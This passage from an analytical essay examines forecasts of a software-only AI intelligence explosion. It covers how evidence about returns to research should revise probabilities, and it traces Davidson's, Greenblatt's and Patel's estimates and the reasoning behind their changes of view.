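| Research labour jumps at full automation | Initial speed-up | At the start | No |

The last question helps prevent the most common mistake, which is counting the same fact twice. For example, someone might lower r after reading that ideas are getting harder to find, but estimates of r already include that effect. The finding would justify a lower r only if there were also evidence that returns will worsen faster than they have so far.

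A larger initial speed-up changes how many months each order of magnitude takes, but it doesn't change the duration curve unless labour is a poor substitute for chips.

### How far one piece of evidence should move a probability

The size of a revision depends on how much more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that r is above 1, which is odds of 1 to 1, and then sees a result that is twice as likely if r is above 1 as if r is below 1. The odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. Starting from 58%, the same result would raise the probability to 73%.

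If the result makes it more likely that r is above 1 but doesn't indicate how far above, the chance of reaching any given length rises in the same proportion. The chance of at least three orders of magnitude rises from 44% to 55%, and the chance of at least six rises from 22% to 28%. The median length of an acceleration, if one starts, stays at 5.2 orders of magnitude. A result that favoured high values of r over values just above 1 would also raise that median.

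Five independent results of this strength would raise an estimate from 50% to 97%. If all five depend on the same fact, they may be worth little more than one, and the right estimate could be close to 67%.

### Davidson's route from 50% to 65%

Davidson's figures from an appendix to his *Takeoff speeds report* show how this works over a series of considerations. He presented a draft of the main paper in March 2023, when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

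| What Davidson had considered | Chance of acceleration | Central r | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that only gets cheaper to run | about 50% | about 1 | about 1 order of magnitude |
| AI that also gets more capable | about 85% | about 3 | about 5 |
| Experiments need chips | about 70% | about 2 | 2–3 |
| Software progress depends on larger hardware | about 65% | no new figure | 2–3 |

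He started with the narrow case in which better software only reduces the computation needed to run AI. Between 2012 and 2017, the computation needed to reach a fixed score on the ImageNet image-recognition test fell 18-fold, while the number of computer vision researchers grew about 19% a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of researchers gave an r of 2.9. He reduced this to 2.2 because work on that test had probably grown faster than the field, and then to 1.7 because researchers had barely tried to save computation before 2012, so some of the gain could happen only once. He guessed that r would fall by a third before full automation, which left 1.1. Two other datasets gave 1.5 and 1.6 after similar corrections.

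The step from 50% to 85% looks like a large change of mind, but the two figures are for different events. An explosion in which AI only gets cheaper is one kind of software-only singularity, so allowing AI to get smarter as well could only raise the probability. How far it should rise depends on how much a smarter AI is worth, and Davidson offered several reasons to think it is worth a lot:

- Most of AI's growing economic importance since 2012 seemed to come from new abilities, rather than from cheaper versions of old ones.
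- People differ enormously in how good they are at software research.
- In the board game Hex, training an AI with ten times as much computation cut the computation it needed during play 15-fold.
- People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests. By what he called a heroic extrapolation, a brain twice the size would be about eight times as productive.

Davidson's reasons overlap, though he described them as roughly "independent". The Hex result and the brain-size argument are both estimates of the value of a more capable mind. Agreement between them makes that value more certain, but they aren't two separate reasons for an explosion. The brain-size argument and the argument about software researchers also both rely on differences in human productivity.

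The overlap is clearest in the model he built on the Hex result, where progress accelerates if r for running efficiency and r for training efficiency add up to more than 1. His values were 1.1 and 1.2, but he derived both from the same image-recognition system, the same 19% growth in researchers and similar discounts. If the number of researchers had actually grown twice as fast, both values would halve and their sum would fall from 2.3 to 1.15.

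Davidson then considered the supply of chips. If AI only gets more efficient, each doubling of efficiency halves the compute an experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips is enough unless each doubling takes more than twice as many experiments as the last. More capable models can take more compute to test, which makes a shortage more likely. He would have been surprised if a shortage stopped an explosion early on, but not if it stopped one after a couple of orders of magnitude.

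So he cut the expected length by about half and the probability by only 15 points. The lower r explains only about half of the cut in length. He had put software about 12 orders of magnitude from its limits. If returns fall in a straight line, lowering r from 3 to 2 shortens the acceleration from eight orders of magnitude to six, or by a quarter. The rest of the cut has to come from a shortage that gets worse as the AI workforce grows.

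The estimate fell by the final five points because some past progress may have come from adapting algorithms to increasingly large machines. The evidence was ambiguous. In one comparison of chess programs, Stockfish from 2021 matched Fritz from 1998 with about 100 times less computation at a small scale, and about 500 times less at a scale 100 times larger. By that measure, better hardware increased the newer algorithm's advantage. But its lead in rating points shrank from about 1,000 to 800, which suggests the opposite.

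Davidson tried not to count this consideration twice. He lowered two of his estimates of r for it but left the ImageNet one alone, saying he had already made the adjustment there. But when he discussed ImageNet, he had raised a similar objection and decided that it didn't justify a lower r. The 25% discount he did apply was for researchers' earlier lack of interest in efficiency. He therefore left the consideration out because he thought an earlier correction covered it, which is the opposite error to double counting.

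### What the steady headline hides

Two years later, Davidson's probability had fallen only from 65% to about 60%, although his central estimate of r at full automation had fallen from about 2 to 1.2. If he had used his later range, a factor of three each way, around the earlier estimate of 2, 82% of the probability would have been above 1. He must therefore have reached 65% by allowing for a wider range of r or for doubts about the model itself.

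The implied length moved in the opposite direction. Davidson's earlier estimate of two to three orders of magnitude measured useful research output per unit of computation, which is close to counting equivalent workers. If each order of magnitude in training efficiency is worth two in workers, his estimate converts to only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in training efficiency. The curve from his and Houlden's later inputs has a median of 5.2 if the acceleration starts. It is higher mainly because those inputs lower r once for the shortage of chips and don't let the shortage worsen, whereas in the earlier report he expected the shortage to end the acceleration. For anyone who thinks his earlier view was right, the 58% stays the same and the rest of the curve drops sharply, much as in the row of the first table where acceleration may stop after two orders of magnitude.

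Another revision affects how long progress accelerates, but not whether it does. The earlier report treated 10³⁰ operations as a low figure for training the first AI that could do all cognitive work, which left six orders of magnitude between AI and human learning. Davidson and Houlden later used 10²⁸, which leaves four. Taking two orders of magnitude off the distance to the limits shortens an acceleration that starts with r at 1.7 by about 0.8 orders of magnitude.

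Second-hand reports leave out most of this. A commenter on the *Appendix* to Greenblatt's 2025 post quoted the 85%, noted that Davidson had later adjusted it to 65%, and said Davidson was "more like 25%" when they last heard, then added "Or maybe not?" The 25% may have been for a different event, since it is the midpoint of the 10–40% that Davidson gave for software alone raising effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

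### Greenblatt's move from 50% to 60%

Greenblatt raised his estimate from 50% to about 60% after Davidson replied with a list of considerations. Three made an explosion more likely: Greenblatt had undervalued smarter AI, overestimated how well people work in parallel, and perhaps overstated how much the supply of useful experiments had grown. Two made it less likely, because on fixed hardware researchers would have no new scales of computing to exploit, and compute would become a tighter constraint as labour grew. Davidson was more pessimistic than Greenblatt about compute overall, but he thought the value of smarter AI outweighed this.

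Greenblatt accepted the point about smarter AI and called it the biggest difference between him and Davidson. He only partly accepted the point about parallel work. Davidson's preferred exponent of 0.4 would make 1,000 average researchers only as productive as one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which Greenblatt found implausible. He thought 0.4 was reasonable for smaller changes, such as going from 100 researchers to 1,000. He had originally used 0.7 and now gave a median of about 0.55.

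A different commenter had found a mistake in the model behind Greenblatt's first calculation, and correcting it lowered his central estimate of r to 0.9. Davidson's argument about smarter AI then doubled it to 1.8. With a range of a factor of three each way, that doubling alone would raise the chance that r is above 1 from 45% to 77%, but Greenblatt moved his own probability by only ten points. His probability was for a gain of more than 500-fold, which an r just above 1 would not produce, and this would partly explain the smaller move. He may also have given some weight to the considerations on the other side.

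Greenblatt also differed from Davidson on how returns would decline. He lowered his estimate in response to Davidson's argument that they might decline steadily, but he thought, without much confidence, that they would probably fall faster near the limits. With the same range for r, a late decline can raise the chance of at least six orders of magnitude from 22% to 42% without changing the chance that acceleration starts. So although both men gave figures of 60%, they could have had very different expectations about how long the acceleration would last.

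### Deciding in advance what would count

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, lists possible observations and rates how strong each would be as evidence. The writer expects some evidence within a year and "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030".

| Observation | Strength, according to the post | Part of the curve it bears on |
|---|---|---|
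| Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit | Strong | Start |
| A good randomised trial finds compounding gains from research labour | Strong | Start |
| Groups with little compute keep making large contributions to algorithms | Strong | Start and length |
| Companies keep making up for less compute with talent | Medium | Start and length |
| AI coding tools make programmers much more productive | Weaker | Speed |
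| Algorithmic progress slows little over the next few years | Relatively weak | Length |

The last column, which is not part of the post, shows that the strongest evidence bears mostly on whether progress accelerates. According to the post, current progress reveals little about how hard it will be to discover more advanced ideas that nobody has yet looked for. Evidence from groups with little compute is an exception. If these groups keep finding important algorithms, a shortage of chips is less likely to end the acceleration after two orders of magnitude, so the whole curve should rise, especially at its far end.

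Writing such a list guards against expecting to change an estimate but not changing it now. Someone who is sure that next year's data will move them from 50% to 67% should already be at 67%. A test that could raise their estimate must also be able to lower it. Suppose an experiment has a 60% chance of a positive result if r is above 1 and a 30% chance if it is not. From 50%, a positive result raises the probability to 67% and a negative one lowers it to 36%. These two estimates average 50% when weighted by how likely each result is.

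The post lists only evidence for a fast takeoff, so readers have to work out what would count against one. If continued contributions from Chinese companies short of chips would be strong evidence for a software-only takeoff, an end to those contributions would be evidence against it. Someone who already expects the contributions to continue should barely change their estimate when they do.

One commenter objected that the record of human research might be nearly useless as evidence. On this view, a software-only singularity depends on some mental ability that AI can increase but people hardly can, such as inventing good theories from very few experiments. Measuring human research before AI gains that ability would be like studying the years before COVID-19 to learn how fast it spreads. The commenter added that if AI able to replace human workers doesn't set off an explosion, that rules out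 only AI at that level of ability, and the next advance might still set one off.

The writer replied that AI would resemble a large human workforce early in a takeoff, so poor returns to human research would still make a takeoff less likely to begin. That seems right for the start of a takeoff, but the objection is stronger for the later part, where an unfamiliar ability could raise r again after it had fallen. The objection also means a series of failures should lower the probability only gradually.

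By late 2026, the evidence had only partly met the post's criteria. METR tentatively credited most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI, but Tadepalli thinks growth in compute for experiments is a likely cause. The post had warned that shortening doubling times would be the most direct sign of high returns, but that the effects of labour and compute would still be hard to separate. It also called for laws requiring companies to publish such evidence, since companies in a race may keep it to themselves.

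### Patel's change of view

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, and thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even a couple of months. He attributes the change to about three months of argument and watching AI improve in fields where answers are easy to check.

Some of his evidence comes from inside AI companies. He cites METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, and Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. Both are about Anthropic in the same year, so they partly measure the same development. He also reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

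Anthropic's figure is mainly evidence about when full automation will arrive. METR's is evidence about speed. It is also weaker evidence about r, because a doubled pace suggests that extra labour still helps. OpenAI's spending measures how much AI its researchers use, but not how much they benefit from it. If use rose sevenfold and the pace rose only slightly, that would be a sign of poor returns.

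The larger influence on Patel was mathematics, where in about three years AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He grants that AI has been best at well-defined problems, and quotes Ord's view that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But he thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a theorem largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company mostly wants a method that works, so trying huge numbers of ideas is more useful to the company.

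As an example, Patel describes an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier than they did. If so, other valuable combinations of known ideas may still be unused, and AI could find them by connecting work from different fields. This part of Patel's case is relevant to whether progress accelerates. Estimates of r from human research wouldn't include improvements that people overlooked, so r could at first be higher than those estimates. But overlooked ideas can run out, so they would raise the early part of the curve more than the later part.

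Sceptics worry most that a shortage of compute for experiments will slow software progress, and rapid progress on mathematical proofs is little evidence against this. A computer can check a finished proof with little compute, but testing a new training method can take a large share of a company's chips. Progress on proofs also gives no evidence about how far software is from its limits.

Someone who accepts all of Patel's evidence should revise their estimate of the date of full automation the most, followed by the speed of progress at that date, and then the chance that r starts above 1. They should hardly change their estimate of the chance that an acceleration, if it starts, lasts six orders of magnitude.
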